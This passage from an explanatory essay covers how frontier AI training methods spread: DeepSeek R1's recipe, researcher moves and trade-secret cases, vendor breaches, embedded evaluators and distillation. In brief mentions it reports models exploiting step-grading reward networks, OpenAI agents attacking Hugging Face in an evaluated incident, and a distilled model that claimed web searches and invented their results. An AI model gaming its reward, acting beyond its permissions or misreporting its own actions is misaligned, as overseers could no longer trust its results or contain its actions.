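The second and third guesses were reasonable. OpenAI had published a paper in 2023 in favour of using a process reward model, which grades each step. The Interconnects post *OpenAI's o1 using "search" was a PSYOP* describes its author's earlier theory that o1 combined process rewards in training with a simple search at each step when in use. The post then sets out the case that all of the "search" happens inside ordinary reinforcement learning.

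DeepSeek tried both step-by-step grading and tree search while developing R1 and reported that neither worked for it. The company found it hard to define a single step in general reasoning and to judge whether a step was correct. A model can also learn to exploit a network that grades its steps. Tree search worked poorly because text has far more possible continuations than a board game has moves. Moonshot reported strong results for Kimi k1.5 without either technique.

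OpenAI's silence probably slowed competitors, since a team that started with tree search could have lost months. But competitors could find out that the simple method was enough by trying it. OpenAI has not published o1's recipe, so it may have used one or both of the techniques that failed for DeepSeek.

### What DeepSeek published

In *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the company described two models. It trained R1-Zero by applying reinforcement learning directly to its pretrained V3 model, with no examples of good reasoning. R1-Zero reasoned well, but its chains of thought were hard to read and mixed languages, usually English and Chinese. R1 was the more usable version, and DeepSeek trained it in four stages:

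1. It tuned the pretrained model on a few thousand readable examples of reasoning.
2. It ran reinforcement learning on reasoning problems, with rewards for correct answers, for the right format and for staying in one language.
3. It had the model generate many answers, kept the best and used them for another round of tuning. This stage used about 600,000 reasoning examples and 200,000 general ones.
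4. It ran reinforcement learning again on a mixture of reasoning problems and ordinary requests, adding rewards based on people's preferences.

Rewarding R1 for staying in one language slightly lowered its performance, but people preferred the results. The survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024, updated after R1 came out) explains that DeepSeek introduced preferences only at the end because early reasoning skills are fragile. DeepSeek first built up those skills with rewards based on simple rules, then added scores from a neural network once the skills were solid.

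R1 scored about 80% on AIME, slightly above the figure OpenAI had reported for o1 in September. The list price per word was about 27 times higher for o1 than for R1. Epoch AI estimates that DeepSeek used about a tenth of the computing power that went into o1, although Epoch calls its figure for o1 speculative.

DeepSeek left out the training problems, the exact form of the rewards and most of the engineering. The newsletter Interconnects called the data "absolutely crucial" and complained that there were few details on the third stage. But it treated R1 as the end of a period in which researchers had only "potentially misleading blog posts" to work from, and predicted that people would build on the recipe immediately.

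A secret that several companies share lasts only until one of them publishes it. If $n$ labs know a method and each has an independent chance $q$ of publishing within a year, the chance that at least one does so is

$$1 - (1 - q)^n$$

If five labs each independently have a 20% chance of publishing a method, there is a 67% chance that at least one will. DeepSeek also had less to lose by publishing than OpenAI did, because it was catching up and already gave away its weights. After January 2025, every frontier lab could read a working recipe, whatever OpenAI, Google or Anthropic kept private. It is less clear how many used it. One of the few direct accounts of a competitor doing so comes from former Meta employees, who described what Llama 4 borrowed from DeepSeek.

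### How well others could reproduce it

The first small reproductions took days. Before the end of January, a group at Berkeley reported that it had used the same approach to train a 3-billion-parameter model to solve number puzzles, for under $30 in computing. The model began to check and revise its attempts, much as R1-Zero had. This reproduced the basic effect on a narrow task but fell far short of a general reasoning model.

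Larger open projects followed by March, and two of them tested which parts of the recipe mattered. Open-Reasoner-Zero used PPO, an older algorithm, instead of GRPO and still outperformed a 32-billion-parameter model that DeepSeek had trained the same way as R1-Zero, so GRPO was not essential. Interconnects had already argued that the rewards and the data are key and that many of the smaller details are interchangeable.

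The other project, DAPO, came from ByteDance and Tsinghua University and is the better evidence of what DeepSeek had left out. When the team ran plain GRPO on the same 32-billion-parameter model DeepSeek had started from, the trained model scored 30 on AIME, while DeepSeek had reported 47. The team reached 50 within two months, but only after making several changes of its own, such as discarding problems on which every attempt was right or every attempt was wrong. It then published its code and data.

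Other researchers found faults in the published method. *DRA-GRPO* (2025) recounts that Zichen Liu and colleagues proposed removing two terms from DeepSeek's formula. One is the division by the standard deviation. The other divides each attempt's contribution by its length, so training discourages long wrong answers less than short ones. DeepSeek had presented R1-Zero's lengthening chains of thought as a sign that it was learning to think for longer, but some of the growth may have come from this flaw. *SEED-GRPO* (2025), which proposed another variant in May 2025, cited more than half a dozen papers of this kind. OpenAI no longer had exclusive use of the basic method, and anyone could now use outsiders' improvements to it.

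### How did rivals catch up so fast?

There are at least four explanations for the releases between November 2024 and February 2025, and several could be true at once.

Reconstruction fits the order of events. OpenAI named the main ingredients in September, and within six months several labs released their first models with the same ingredients. Interconnects' article on R1 concludes that new technical recipes "normally aren’t moats", because a proof of concept or a leak usually gets the knowledge out. But DeepSeek can hardly have started from nothing in September, since ten weeks is very little time to choose a method, build the software, collect the problems and train a model.

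DeepSeek clearly had not, since it had published GRPO in February and used it to train a maths model with 7 billion parameters that beat open models up to ten times larger. The Allen Institute for AI, an American non-profit, was also using reinforcement learning with checkable answers before R1 came out, but it trained its models for hundreds of steps at most, while DeepSeek trained R1-Zero for thousands. Interconnects, whose author worked on the institute's models, describes the first two stages of R1 as scaled-up versions of ideas already under discussion. Independent work therefore explains why DeepSeek already had the components of the method, but it explains less well why four companies released reasoning models within about three months of each other, unless their starting models all became good enough at the same time.

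Leaks are harder to assess because those involved have reasons to keep quiet. Before R1, rumours circulated that OpenAI had trained o1 by reinforcement learning without first showing it examples, but Interconnects notes that it wasn't clear how this worked. The hearsay about OpenAI's mistaken assumption implies that rivals were further behind in September 2024 than they would probably have been if detailed leaks had been common. DeepSeek may also have trained R1 partly on o1's answers, as Fortune (2025) reported, though OpenAI would find this hard to prove without access to DeepSeek's internal data.

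The most plausible account combines the first two explanations. Several labs had most of the parts by mid-2024, and they put them together at scale because o1 showed that the approach worked. If so, OpenAI protected its lead better by hiding the result for ten months than by hiding the method afterwards. Confirming this would require internal records, especially of when each lab moved its researchers and chips onto the problem.

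## Researchers who change employers, talk across labs and share suppliers

A lab that has seen a rival succeed can try to hire someone who did the work. Much of what a researcher brings after two years on a rival's reasoning models is general skill, such as a feel for when a training run is going wrong. Most of this skill is tacit, so new colleagues learn it by working alongside the researcher.

The researcher also remembers what failed. In the earlier example of ten equally promising directions, a new hire who has watched six of them fail cuts the average number of attempts from 5.5 to 2.5. If an attempt costs $20 million, the expected saving is $60 million, even though the hire hasn't explained how to do anything. But knowing about the failures only helps if they happened because the ideas were bad. A researcher who had seen reinforcement learning fail on an older, weaker model might have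 steered a new employer away from a method that now works.

Researchers who change employers may also take confidential details with them, such as code, reward settings and the make-up of the training data. They can memorise a few settings, but they need a copy of the files to bring tens of thousands of lines of code.

### What the law lets a researcher use

People can use their general skills wherever they work, but confidential details may be legally protected. The Defend Trade Secrets Act, a 2016 US federal law, protects information that is valuable because others don't know it, provided the owner takes reasonable steps to keep it secret. A company breaks this law if it acquires a secret by improper means, or discloses or uses one without consent. Confidentiality agreements also continue to bind researchers after they leave.

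According to the official commentary on the model statute that most American states have adopted, a trade secret can include expensive research proving that a process won't work. In practice, a former employer would struggle to enforce this, because a researcher who quietly avoids repeating a failed experiment leaves no evidence, and nobody can order them to repeat it.

California courts give employees considerable freedom to use what they know in a new job. Beck Reed Riden's *The New York Times Features Sarah Tishler’s Analysis of Legal Gray Areas*, which collects commentary by a trade-secrets lawyer, cites a 2020 case that Apple won as the defendant. The appeal court held that a company can't sue a former employee merely for using "his or her own knowledge" at a new employer, because that would in effect impose a non-compete agreement after the fact.

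A non-compete agreement bars an employee from joining a competitor for a fixed period after leaving. California, where most American frontier labs do much of their research, treats these agreements as void. Since January 2024, employees there have been able to sue over them, even if they signed in another state, and employers have had to tell staff that existing agreements are void. A researcher there can therefore leave OpenAI and start at Anthropic immediately.

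British courts will enforce a non-compete if it is no wider than the employer reasonably needs. Citing former employees, Business Insider reported in April 2025 that London-based Google DeepMind was holding some British staff to non-competes of six months or a year and paying them throughout. Google said it used such agreements selectively and that its contracts were in line with the market.

DeepSeek released a reasoning model comparable to o1-preview only ten weeks after it, so a researcher who had to wait a year after leaving DeepMind might find that everyone knew their newest secret by the time they could start work. Their general skill would lose much less of its value. The restriction therefore works best on compact ideas that soon lose their value, which are also the ones that leak most easily by other routes.

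The best evidence that non-competes reduce movement comes from Michigan, which seems to have legalised them by accident in 1985. *Mobility, Skills, and the Michigan Non-Compete Experiment* (Marx, Strumsky and Fleming, 2009) found that Michigan inventors afterwards changed employers less often than inventors in states whose law had stayed the same. The effect was stronger for inventors who specialised in narrow technical fields, as many AI researchers do. This evidence covers only job changes, though, and the techniques that DeepMind's staff know could still reach California in other ways.

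### How many researchers move

Nobody publishes a full count of moves between frontier labs. The most detailed list available is Keenable's *Half of all frontier-lab moves ended at Meta*, which covers 51 moves between January 2025 and 27 August 2026. It includes only direct moves by named technical staff whose old and new employers both develop frontier models, and it relies on press reports and other public sources. Keenable compiled the list automatically with its own software and says it did not verify the entries, so some may be wrong.

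The most common move on this list was from OpenAI to Meta, with 13 cases, most of them around the launch of Meta's superintelligence lab in June 2025. There were 11 moves that month, 10 of them to Meta, and another eight in July. The remaining 18 months or so averaged fewer than two moves each. In June 2026, five researchers on the list left Google DeepMind. Four went to Anthropic, including John Jumper, who shared a Nobel Prize for AlphaFold. The fifth, Noam Shazeer, a co-author of the transformer paper and co-leader of Gemini, went to OpenAI.

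Some researchers return to a former employer. Former OpenAI chief technology officer Mira Murati founded Thinking Machines Lab with several former colleagues. Two of her co-founders, Barret Zoph and Luke Metz, returned to OpenAI in January 2026 and, according to Keenable, both moved again in August. Axios' *AI's talent wars have a loyalty problem* reports that Lilian Weng was the fourth co-founder to leave within a year, and cites a report by The Information that she was also rejoining OpenAI. Someone who returns already knows how the old lab works and can tell colleagues what a competitor has been trying.

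SignalFire, a venture capital firm that tracks careers through data such as public professional profiles, reported in May 2025 that engineers were eight times as likely to leave OpenAI for Anthropic as to go the other way. For moves between DeepMind and Anthropic, the ratio was nearly 11 to 1 in Anthropic's favor. By this method Anthropic gained the most, whereas in Keenable's list Meta did.

The two sources differ partly because SignalFire's figures came out before Meta's hiring spree, and partly because they count different people. Journalists report on Nobel laureates and nine-figure pay offers but rarely on ordinary engineers who change jobs, so press-based lists omit many of the people who know how to keep a training run going. Profiles cover more of them, because engineers update their profiles when they move. But profiles often omit what a person worked on, and some people in secretive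 jobs leave theirs vague. Neither source shows whether a technique moved with the person.

### What Meta's hiring can tell us

Meta's spending in 2025 is the nearest thing to an experiment in buying know-how. Llama 4 disappointed many developers when it came out that April. Two months later, Meta paid about $14 billion for a 49% stake in Scale AI, a data supplier, and put Scale's chief executive, Alexandr Wang, in charge of its new lab. Then it started recruiting from competitors. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, claimed Meta had offered some of his staff signing bonuses of $100 million. A senior Meta executive said Altman was exaggerating and that offers of that size were made only for a few leadership posts.

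Some recruits had worked together for years. Lucas Beyer, Alexander Kolesnikov and Xiaohua Zhai were colleagues at Google, then moved together to OpenAI and later to Meta. If know-how is spread across a team, as it was at Los Alamos, hiring a group should bring over more of it than hiring the same number of strangers.

In April 2026 Meta released Muse Spark, the first model from Wang's lab, about ten months after the main wave of hiring. The new staff therefore needed at most about ten months to help produce a model, and they may have had the important techniques running within weeks. The release is weak evidence of what they contributed, because Meta also spent heavily on chips over the same months, could read DeepSeek's papers like everyone else, and already had many capable researchers before 2025. Any gain in Muse Spark's capability over Llama 4 reflects all of these as well as the new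 hires' work, and Meta has not published the recipe that would help to separate them.

Meta's experience also suggests that a lab can't easily keep hired know-how to itself. Axios notes that several of the recruits soon left, some of them for OpenAI. Meta kept whatever they had already taught their colleagues, but they could now take knowledge of Meta's work to its competitors. Axios also points out that frequent departures interrupt research that depends on teams staying together. Recruits need time to pass on what they know, and may leave before they have done so.

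### xAI's case against OpenAI

Companies in California can't stop a researcher from joining a competitor, so some sue over what the researcher took. American companies filed a record 1,552 federal trade-secret cases in 2025. California's ban on non-competes may not explain the number of these cases in the state, although lawyers often blame it. The only study to test this directly, which Beck Reed Riden cites, found that the apparent link faded after adjusting for the state's population.

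xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, sued OpenAI in September 2025. Its complaint centred on two engineers, Xuechen Li and Jimmy Fraiture. OpenAI's *Motion to Dismiss, or in the Alternative, to Strike* (2025) recounts the allegations in order to rebut them, so it is one party's version. According to this filing, xAI alleged that an OpenAI recruiter sent Li a link to a cloud storage location, and that Li uploaded xAI's source code to his personal cloud account the next day. It also alleged that he disclosed confidential information in an interview presentation. Fraiture had allegedly downloaded code too, but xAI accepted that he deleted it before starting at OpenAI.

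OpenAI replied that the link led to personnel paperwork and that the presentation never took place. Li never became an OpenAI employee. OpenAI also argued that xAI had described misconduct by individuals but had not alleged that any of the code reached OpenAI.

Judge Rita Lin dismissed the complaint in February 2026 but allowed xAI to amend it. xAI narrowed the final version to the presentation, in which Li allegedly revealed the reinforcement learning and other post-training techniques behind its Grok 4 model. That makes the case one of the few about how a frontier lab trains its models. Lin dismissed the final version on 15 June and did not allow xAI to amend it again.

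Beck Reed Riden's commentary sets out the judge's two reasons, one of which concerned what OpenAI knew. xAI relied on its claim that Li had shown or read out a slide marked "confidential". Even if he had, OpenAI's engineers could have thought the word referred to the recruitment process, or that the material was sensitive but not a trade secret. When an innocent explanation is just as plausible, a plaintiff has to plead facts that tend to rule it out, and xAI had not done so.

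Her other reason, which matters more for how techniques spread, was that OpenAI would not have acquired the techniques merely by hearing them from Li. She held that acquiring a secret requires some active conduct, and xAI claimed only that OpenAI had received the techniques. A candidate who volunteers a former employer's methods therefore takes a legal risk, but the company takes one only if it sought the secret or knowingly goes on to use it. Blumberg reports in *OpenAI's feud with Musk's xAI carries on* that Lin also treated asking a recruit about past work as a routine part of hiring.

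xAI gave notice in July that it would appeal. On the same day OpenAI asked for just over $1 million in legal fees, arguing that xAI had sued in bad faith. Lin refused on 30 September. Konnath (2026), in *OpenAI Loses $1M Fee Award After Defeating SpaceXAI Suit*, explains that she found xAI's allegations inadequate but not "objectively specious", the standard for awarding fees.

The case ended before xAI had to show that OpenAI had used its methods. Beck Reed Riden's *The Black Box Problem in AI Trade Secret Litigation* suggests that showing this might have been harder still. An outsider cannot detect a stolen reward formula in a finished model, and two labs can arrive at similar formulas independently. xAI would have needed OpenAI's internal records, but courts normally order a company to hand over such records only after a case survives a motion to dismiss. Neither the filing of the lawsuit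 nor its failure is therefore evidence of whether techniques spread from xAI to OpenAI.

### Apple's case against OpenAI

Apple sued OpenAI on 10 July 2026 over hardware. The case shows what kind of conduct a court takes more seriously, though it doesn't directly concern training methods. Apple named Tang Tan, a former Apple executive who is now OpenAI's chief hardware officer, and Chang Liu, a former Apple engineer. Liu allegedly kept an Apple laptop, used a fault in Apple's login system to reach its network after he left, and downloaded dozens of files while working for OpenAI. Tan allegedly asked candidates to bring "actual parts" to interviews and used Apple's internal code names to ask about unreleased products.

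Apple alleged that OpenAI's people sought out secrets, and cited an internal Apple document as proof that they knew about Apple's confidentiality rules. Beck Reed Riden observes that xAI's allegations lacked these elements. OpenAI denies wrongdoing. In August it asked the court to dismiss the case, saying that Tan had followed normal recruiting practice and that Liu was trying to help a former colleague, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Seeks Dismissal of Apple Trade Secrets Lawsuit* (2026). In its original complaint, Apple admitted that it didn't know what OpenAI had done with the information.

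At a hearing on 14 October, Judge Edward Davila said he was "highly likely" to grant Apple an injunction. OpenAI then agreed not to use the disputed secrets while the case continues and to have 14 employees' devices copied, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI vows not to use trade secrets allegedly taken from Apple*. The judge can enforce this agreement, but it isn't a finding that OpenAI stole anything. More than 400 former Apple employees work at OpenAI, and Apple's lawyer told the court that only "a few" of them were at fault.

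OpenAI countersued in late November, accusing Apple of taking secrets about an unreleased OpenAI device through an employee who had returned to Apple. Apple says it has found no evidence of this. Larson's *OpenAI accuses Apple of trade secret theft, unfair hiring restrictions* describes a further claim that Apple's employment agreements treat everything non-public that staff learn there as confidential, whether or not it is a trade secret. If courts accepted such a broad definition, it could restrict the use of general skills almost as much as a non-compete would.

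On 30 November Apple asked to expand its complaint. It now says that it has identified at least 481 stolen trade secrets and that Tan copied tens of thousands of confidential files to a personal computer, according to Mekelburg's *Apple alleges OpenAI stole 481 trade secrets, flags hardware chief's role*. No court has yet ruled on whether these claims are true.

Both cases depended on files, devices and a recruiter's requests. A former employer has very little to sue over when a researcher brings only experience to a new job, even if that experience includes a very valuable idea.

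### Talk between rivals

Researchers can also pass on know-how without changing jobs. In *Cooperation Between Rivals* (1987), the MIT economist Eric von Hippel studied American steel minimills, small plants that make steel from scrap. He reported that engineers at nearly all the firms he studied routinely traded process know-how with competitors. An engineer with a problem would call someone they had met at a conference. That person would consider whether the answer was vital to their own firm and whether the caller was likely to be useful in future. If they helped, they expected help in return.

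Von Hippel explained with a simple model why firms might benefit from this. Suppose two rivals each have one piece of know-how that the other lacks. Each piece is worth $r$ to any firm that can use it, plus a bonus $d$ to its owner for as long as the rival doesn't have it. A firm that keeps its secret and learns nothing gets $r + d$. If the two firms swap, each has two pieces but no exclusivity, and gets $2r$. Swapping is better for both when

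$$2r > r + d, \quad \text{that is, when } r > d$$

A fix for a common hardware fault might save each lab that uses it $3 million and be worth another $1 million to a lab that has it exclusively. If two labs each had a different fix of this kind, each would gain $4 million by keeping quiet or $6 million by trading. If each instead had a different new training method, worth $30 million in use and another $100 million in exclusivity, each would gain $130 million by keeping quiet but only $60 million by trading. The model therefore predicts that engineers at rival labs will trade fixes fairly freely and keep quiet about breakthroughs.

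A firm could gain even more by taking the other's secret and giving nothing back, so trading secrets depends on people who expect to need each other again. AI researchers in San Francisco are in this position, since many have worked together before and may do so again. But a researcher who lets a secret slip at a party may gain a friend or a job offer, while the employer is harmed. Some breakthroughs will probably leak this way even when no company would choose to trade them.

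The evidence of how much frontier researchers tell each other is only anecdotal. In their Redwood Research essay, Buck and Anders report that some AI companies are good at tracking rumours about competitors, and that friends at one company are often a source of gossip about another. They say researchers have occasionally volunteered what seemed to be important proprietary information. They also say that people at OpenAI and Anthropic knew about the Chinchilla scaling result before DeepMind published it, but they don't explain how. Those companies could have found it through their own experiments.

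### How much an insider knows

The same essay contains a rare attempt to put a number on what staff know that outsiders don't. Buck Shlegeris, who runs the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, estimated that joining a frontier lab and learning what its employees learn would be as useful to him as knowing now what he would otherwise know in 2.5 months.

This figure is his own judgement, based on what insiders know in three areas. He thought their biggest advantage was knowing how labs train models to behave safely and how the organisations work in practice. Early knowledge of new models' capabilities came second. It used to matter more, because labs could hold a model for longer before release. OpenAI finished pretraining GPT-4 about seven months before releasing it, but competition now pushes labs to release models sooner. He ranked knowledge of algorithms and architecture last. The AI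 company staff he asked gave a similar median answer, but he doesn't say how many he asked and would like someone to do a proper survey.

The estimate measures how useful inside information is to someone trying to make AI safer, not how long techniques take to spread between labs. Much of what a rival would pay for has little value for safety work. Shlegeris, for example, considers secret data mixes unimportant, but an engineer trying to match a competitor's model might want them more than anything else. The figure could easily be higher for a rival lab.

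Shlegeris also talks to lab researchers all the time, so he already knows some of what a new employee would learn. An outsider without his contacts would gain more by joining a lab. Employees don't see everything either, because labs restrict some information internally. Shlegeris guesses that a technical employee closes more than half of the gap in knowledge between an outside researcher and the chief executive, but still has to wait for news of other companies. His conclusion is one informed person's guess, and he says he isn't very sure of it. It suggests that a well-connected outsider is months rather than years behind, but it can't support a more precise estimate.

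### Suppliers who work for several labs

Frontier labs buy from many of the same companies. Data vendors are the suppliers most likely to see part of the training recipe. They hire people to write example answers, compare models' outputs and draft rubrics, which are checklists for scoring answers. A vendor can infer what a lab is working on from its orders. If a lab suddenly orders thousands of hard legal problems with checkable answers, it is probably training a model on legal reasoning.

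After Meta bought a stake in Scale AI, press reports said that Google, Scale's largest customer, planned to leave because it feared exposing its research priorities to a competitor. OpenAI also wound down its work with Scale, though it said it had begun doing so before the deal.

A breach at Mercor in March 2026 showed how much data one vendor can hold. The San Francisco start-up recruits doctors, lawyers, programmers and winners of maths competitions to produce training data, and its customers included OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta. The attackers broke into a widely used security scanner and used credentials stolen there to publish malicious versions of LiteLLM, free software that connects programs to AI models. These versions were online for only about 40 minutes, but one reached Mercor's systems and collected passwords and access keys. The hackers claimed to have taken four terabytes of data.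 Mercor confirmed a security incident, and Meta suspended its work with the company.

Published analyses of the stolen material describe scoring rubrics, comparisons of models' answers and records of how customers checked quality. One customer had reviewers judge a model's chain of thought separately from its final answer. Many rubrics reportedly used yes-or-no criteria, and an answer that failed certain criteria received no credit. The labs have not confirmed these details.

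A rival with these files would learn what several labs consider a good answer, which is an important part of post-training, but not how the labs turn the scores into changes in a model's weights or mix the tasks with other data. One rubric reportedly had at least a dozen dated versions, and a thief could read the latest one without knowing which mistakes had led to the changes. The breach is therefore evidence that parts of several labs' training recipes leaked, but the published accounts don't identify a lab that has used them.

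A vendor can also spread know-how legally. Its staff get better at writing rubrics with every contract and use that skill for the next customer, even if they never reveal a document. This probably makes different labs' training data more alike over time, although outsiders can't see enough of the data to check.

### Evaluators inside the labs

In September 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI both said they would bring in embedded evaluators, outside specialists who work within a lab to assess its models' risks. Dario Amodei said the evaluators should be able to publish their key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI promised them editorial independence. In October, Reuters reported that both companies had nevertheless sought significant control over what evaluators could publish. Two people familiar with the talks told Reuters the labs feared that reports would reveal trade secrets and that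 evaluators might take proprietary information to competitors.

The measures discussed included having lab employees watch the evaluators work, and barring anyone embedded at one lab from working at another at the same time. The second rule would stop an evaluator from comparing two labs' current methods, but it would do less to stop them from taking what they remember to the next lab.

The companies disputed parts of this account. Anthropic said that evaluators it had worked with before controlled their own methods, conclusions and publications, but that it reserved the right to comment on and approve reports by new firms. OpenAI said it did not seek approval over the full text of reports, but redacted confidential information and let evaluators say whether it had made major redactions. One of Reuters' sources said that Anthropic's talks with some evaluators had shifted between 5 and 8 October,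 so the terms were still changing.

A detail of how a lab trained a model may be both commercially valuable and important for judging the model's risks, so protecting secrets can weaken an outside evaluation. Redwood Research and METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, wrote a report on how OpenAI's agents came to attack the software company Hugging Face. OpenAI redacted non-public information from it. The two organisations said they had removed nothing else important to their conclusions, but they acknowledged that fear of discouraging developers from inviting outsiders in had influenced how they wrote and redacted the report.

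Reuters' account mentions no case of an evaluator passing a technique to a competitor. The dispute is evidence that the labs fear such leaks, though they also have a commercial reason to want control over unflattering reports. Evaluators are few and work under contract, while a lab's own researchers can leave for a competitor whenever they like.

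## Training on a rival's outputs

A developer can also learn from a competitor's model without hiring or meeting anyone who built it. In distillation, a developer trains one model, called the student, on the outputs of another, called the teacher. Labs routinely do this with their own models. Google makes its fast, cheap Gemini Flash models by distilling larger Gemini models, according to Toner's *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary* (2026). Labs object when a competitor uses their model as the teacher.

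### From probabilities to text

The name "distillation" comes from *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network* (Hinton, Vinyals and Dean, 2015), a Google paper that applied the method to image and speech recognition. A network that classifies pictures gives every possible answer a probability. In one of the paper's examples, a network has only a small chance of mistaking a BMW for a garbage truck, but that mistake is still many times more likely than mistaking it for a carrot. These small probabilities contain information about how the teacher network generalises that the label "BMW" leaves out.

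They are often too close to zero to affect training, so Hinton and his co-authors flattened them with a setting called the temperature, $T$:

$$q_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

Here $z_i$ is the teacher's raw score for answer $i$ and $q_i$ is the resulting probability. Suppose that at the normal temperature of 1 the teacher gives BMW 99%, garbage truck 0.99% and carrot 0.01%. At a temperature of 2, these become about 90%, 9% and 1%. The student then adjusts its own probabilities $p_i$, at the same temperature, to reduce the loss

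$$L_{\text{soft}} = -\sum_i q_i \ln p_i$$

When a developer trains on the teacher's probabilities, two students that both give BMW 60% can have different losses. A student that gives garbage truck 30% and carrot 10% has a loss of 0.59, while one that gives garbage truck 10% and carrot 30% has a loss of 0.68. If the developer trained on the label alone, both losses would be $-\ln 0.6 = 0.51$, and training would not favour the more sensible student.

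On a standard test of handwritten digits, a large network made 67 errors and a smaller one made 146. When the smaller network (the student) also learned to match the probabilities of the large one (the teacher), it made 74. The researchers then removed every 3 from a student's training examples. After they corrected its bias against answering "3", the student recognised 98.6% of the 3s in the test. They chose the size of that correction using the test itself, which inflates the result, but the student had clearly learned something about 3s from the probabilities the teacher gave for images of other digits.

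Companies that sell access to a closed model usually give customers the text it writes, without the probability of every word it might have written. Kim and Rush (2016), in *Sequence-Level Knowledge Distillation*, developed a version for machine translation that needs only the text. The teacher translates a large set of sentences, and the student trains on the translations as if people had written them. The loss is

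$$L_{\text{text}} = -\sum_{j=1}^{J} \ln p(\hat{y}_j \mid x, \hat{y}_{<j})$$

where $x$ is the prompt, $\hat{y}_j$ is the $j$-th token the teacher wrote, and $p$ is the probability the student gives that token after the prompt and the earlier tokens. If the student gives the three tokens of a short answer probabilities of 0.5, 0.8 and 0.25, the loss is $-\ln 0.1 = 2.30$. If training raises them to 0.8, 0.9 and 0.5, the loss falls to 1.02. A model learns from web pages in pretraining in the same way, so a developer needs no special software to distil a rival's text. *KD4MT* (2026), a survey of distillation in translation, calls the two versions soft and hard distillation.

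A single piece of text gives the student much less information than the teacher's full probabilities would. For German to English, Kim and Rush found that a single translation accounted for only 1.3% of the teacher's probability on average. Even so, their best student ran ten times faster than its teacher with little loss of quality. A developer can recover more of the missing information by collecting many answers to the same prompt. If the teacher chooses words according to its probabilities, the average text loss approaches the soft loss as the number of answers grows.

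### What the student gets

Distillation passes on the teacher's behaviour and some of its skill, but not the method that produced them. Suppose a rival obtained thousands of o1's chains of thought, in which the model makes a mistake, notices it and corrects it. A student model trained on them would check its work more often. But the text would look much the same whether OpenAI had trained o1 by reinforcement learning, by tree search or on examples written by people. Outsiders guessing at o1's training might have found some hints in the chains, but they could not have confirmed which method OpenAI used.

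Toner, who runs a research centre at Georgetown University and once sat on OpenAI's board, divides a lab's valuable secrets into trained models, algorithms, training data and hardware. She puts distillation mainly under data. Distillation can let a developer speed up or skip some stages of training, but it doesn't copy the teacher model's weights, and the developer still needs its own training process.

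### The o1 experiment

The clearest public test on a frontier model is the second part of *O1 Replication Journey* (Huang, Zou and colleagues, 2024), from a team based mainly at Shanghai Jiao Tong University. The team first tried to rebuild o1's reasoning with tree search. It then tried distillation, which produced results about ten weeks after OpenAI released o1-preview.

The researchers collected olympiad-level maths problems with numerical answers. They took a 72-billion-parameter maths model from Alibaba and trained it on solutions that one of OpenAI's cheaper models had rewritten to be longer and more detailed. Then they trained it on tens of thousands of long solutions from o1, without using reinforcement learning in either stage.

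| Model | AIME 2024, out of 30 | MATH500 |
|---|---|---|
| o1-preview | 12 | 85.5% |
| The distilled student | 13 | 87.2% |
| o1-mini | 21 | 90.0% |

Huang and colleagues announced that the student had surpassed o1-preview, but on AIME it led by only one problem, which could easily be luck. It was eight problems behind o1-mini, a smaller OpenAI model that one caption suggests was the actual teacher. They also gave no AIME score for Alibaba's model before the training, so it isn't clear how much of the student's score of 13 came from o1. The experiment is good evidence that a university team in Shanghai could quickly get close to o1-preview's capability in maths without knowing OpenAI's technique.

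In a second experiment, the team tested whether the benefits extended beyond maths. It selected about 5,000 of o1's solutions, had them translated into Chinese, and trained a general Alibaba model on 10,750 examples in the two languages. Three experts then rated answers to 100 general questions, and the average rose from 81.6 to 88.0 on one set and from 77.2 to 87.2 on another. The experts may have been rewarding answers for being longer and better organised. But accuracy fell on all three factual tests, by more than six points on one, and a safety score fell from 92 to 86.5. The model had learned to write like a careful researcher, but it had no web access, and it sometimes described searching the web and invented the results.

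Later work suggests that imitation is very effective within a subject but less reliable outside it. DeepSeek's R1 paper compared two ways of training the same 32-billion-parameter model. The model scored 47% on AIME after reinforcement learning and about 73% after training on R1's answers. DeepSeek still concluded that going beyond the current limits might need stronger starting models and more reinforcement learning. In July 2025 Maggie Huan and colleagues trained two versions of one model on maths alone, one by imitating a larger model's solutions and the other by reinforcement learning. The reinforcement learning version carried more of its improvement over to other subjects, while the imitating version lost some of its general ability. These were open models far smaller than today's frontier models, so the size of the effect at the frontier is unknown.

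### Is the teacher a ceiling?

Huang and colleagues argued that a distilled model can never truly surpass its teacher. This is too strong, because a developer can choose which answers to keep. Suppose a teacher solves a certain kind of problem 40% of the time and makes eight attempts at each one. If the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one right answer is

$$1 - 0.6^8 \approx 98\%$$

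A developer who can check a teacher's answers can build an entirely correct training set by keeping only the correct ones, even if the teacher is usually wrong. In practice, the gain is smaller because a teacher tends to fail repeatedly on the same hard problems. Once the student has learned what it can from imitation, the developer can continue training it with reinforcement learning.

Huang and colleagues also warned, more persuasively, that a lab that relies on distillation may not learn to build the next advance, because its researchers never solve the problems that produced the last one. Those researchers might become good at collecting data but remain dependent on whoever trains the teacher. The team worried especially about students who learn only shortcuts and never reason from first principles. They offered no measurements of this, and a company can do both distillation and original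 work. DeepSeek, the developer that American labs have accused most often of distillation, also invented GRPO.

### Accusations and denials

After R1 came out in January 2025, press reports said OpenAI researchers suspected DeepSeek had trained it on outputs from OpenAI's models. When *Nature* reviewed the R1 paper for publication that September, DeepSeek told the referees that R1 had not learned by copying reasoning examples from OpenAI's models, according to Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper*. DeepSeek also acknowledged that the underlying model had trained on web pages, which contain text from other AI systems.

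Huan Sun, a researcher at Ohio State University, called DeepSeek's denial as convincing as anything one could expect in a publication. Lewis Tunstall, one of the referees, said he couldn't be completely sure, but that other labs' replications suggested DeepSeek's recipe was good enough without OpenAI's examples. DeepSeek did not release its training data, so nobody outside the company can confirm the denial. The denial also covers only reasoning examples, not other uses of OpenAI's outputs.

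According to Just Security, OpenAI told a US House committee in February 2026 that DeepSeek employees had found ways around its access restrictions and systematically harvested its models' outputs. The same month, in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, another Chinese developer, of collecting more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It attributed over 13 million of these to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 150,000 to DeepSeek. Anthropic also said that DeepSeek had Claude grade answers for use in reinforcement learning. If so, DeepSeek got the grades from a rival's model but still needed its own method for training on them.

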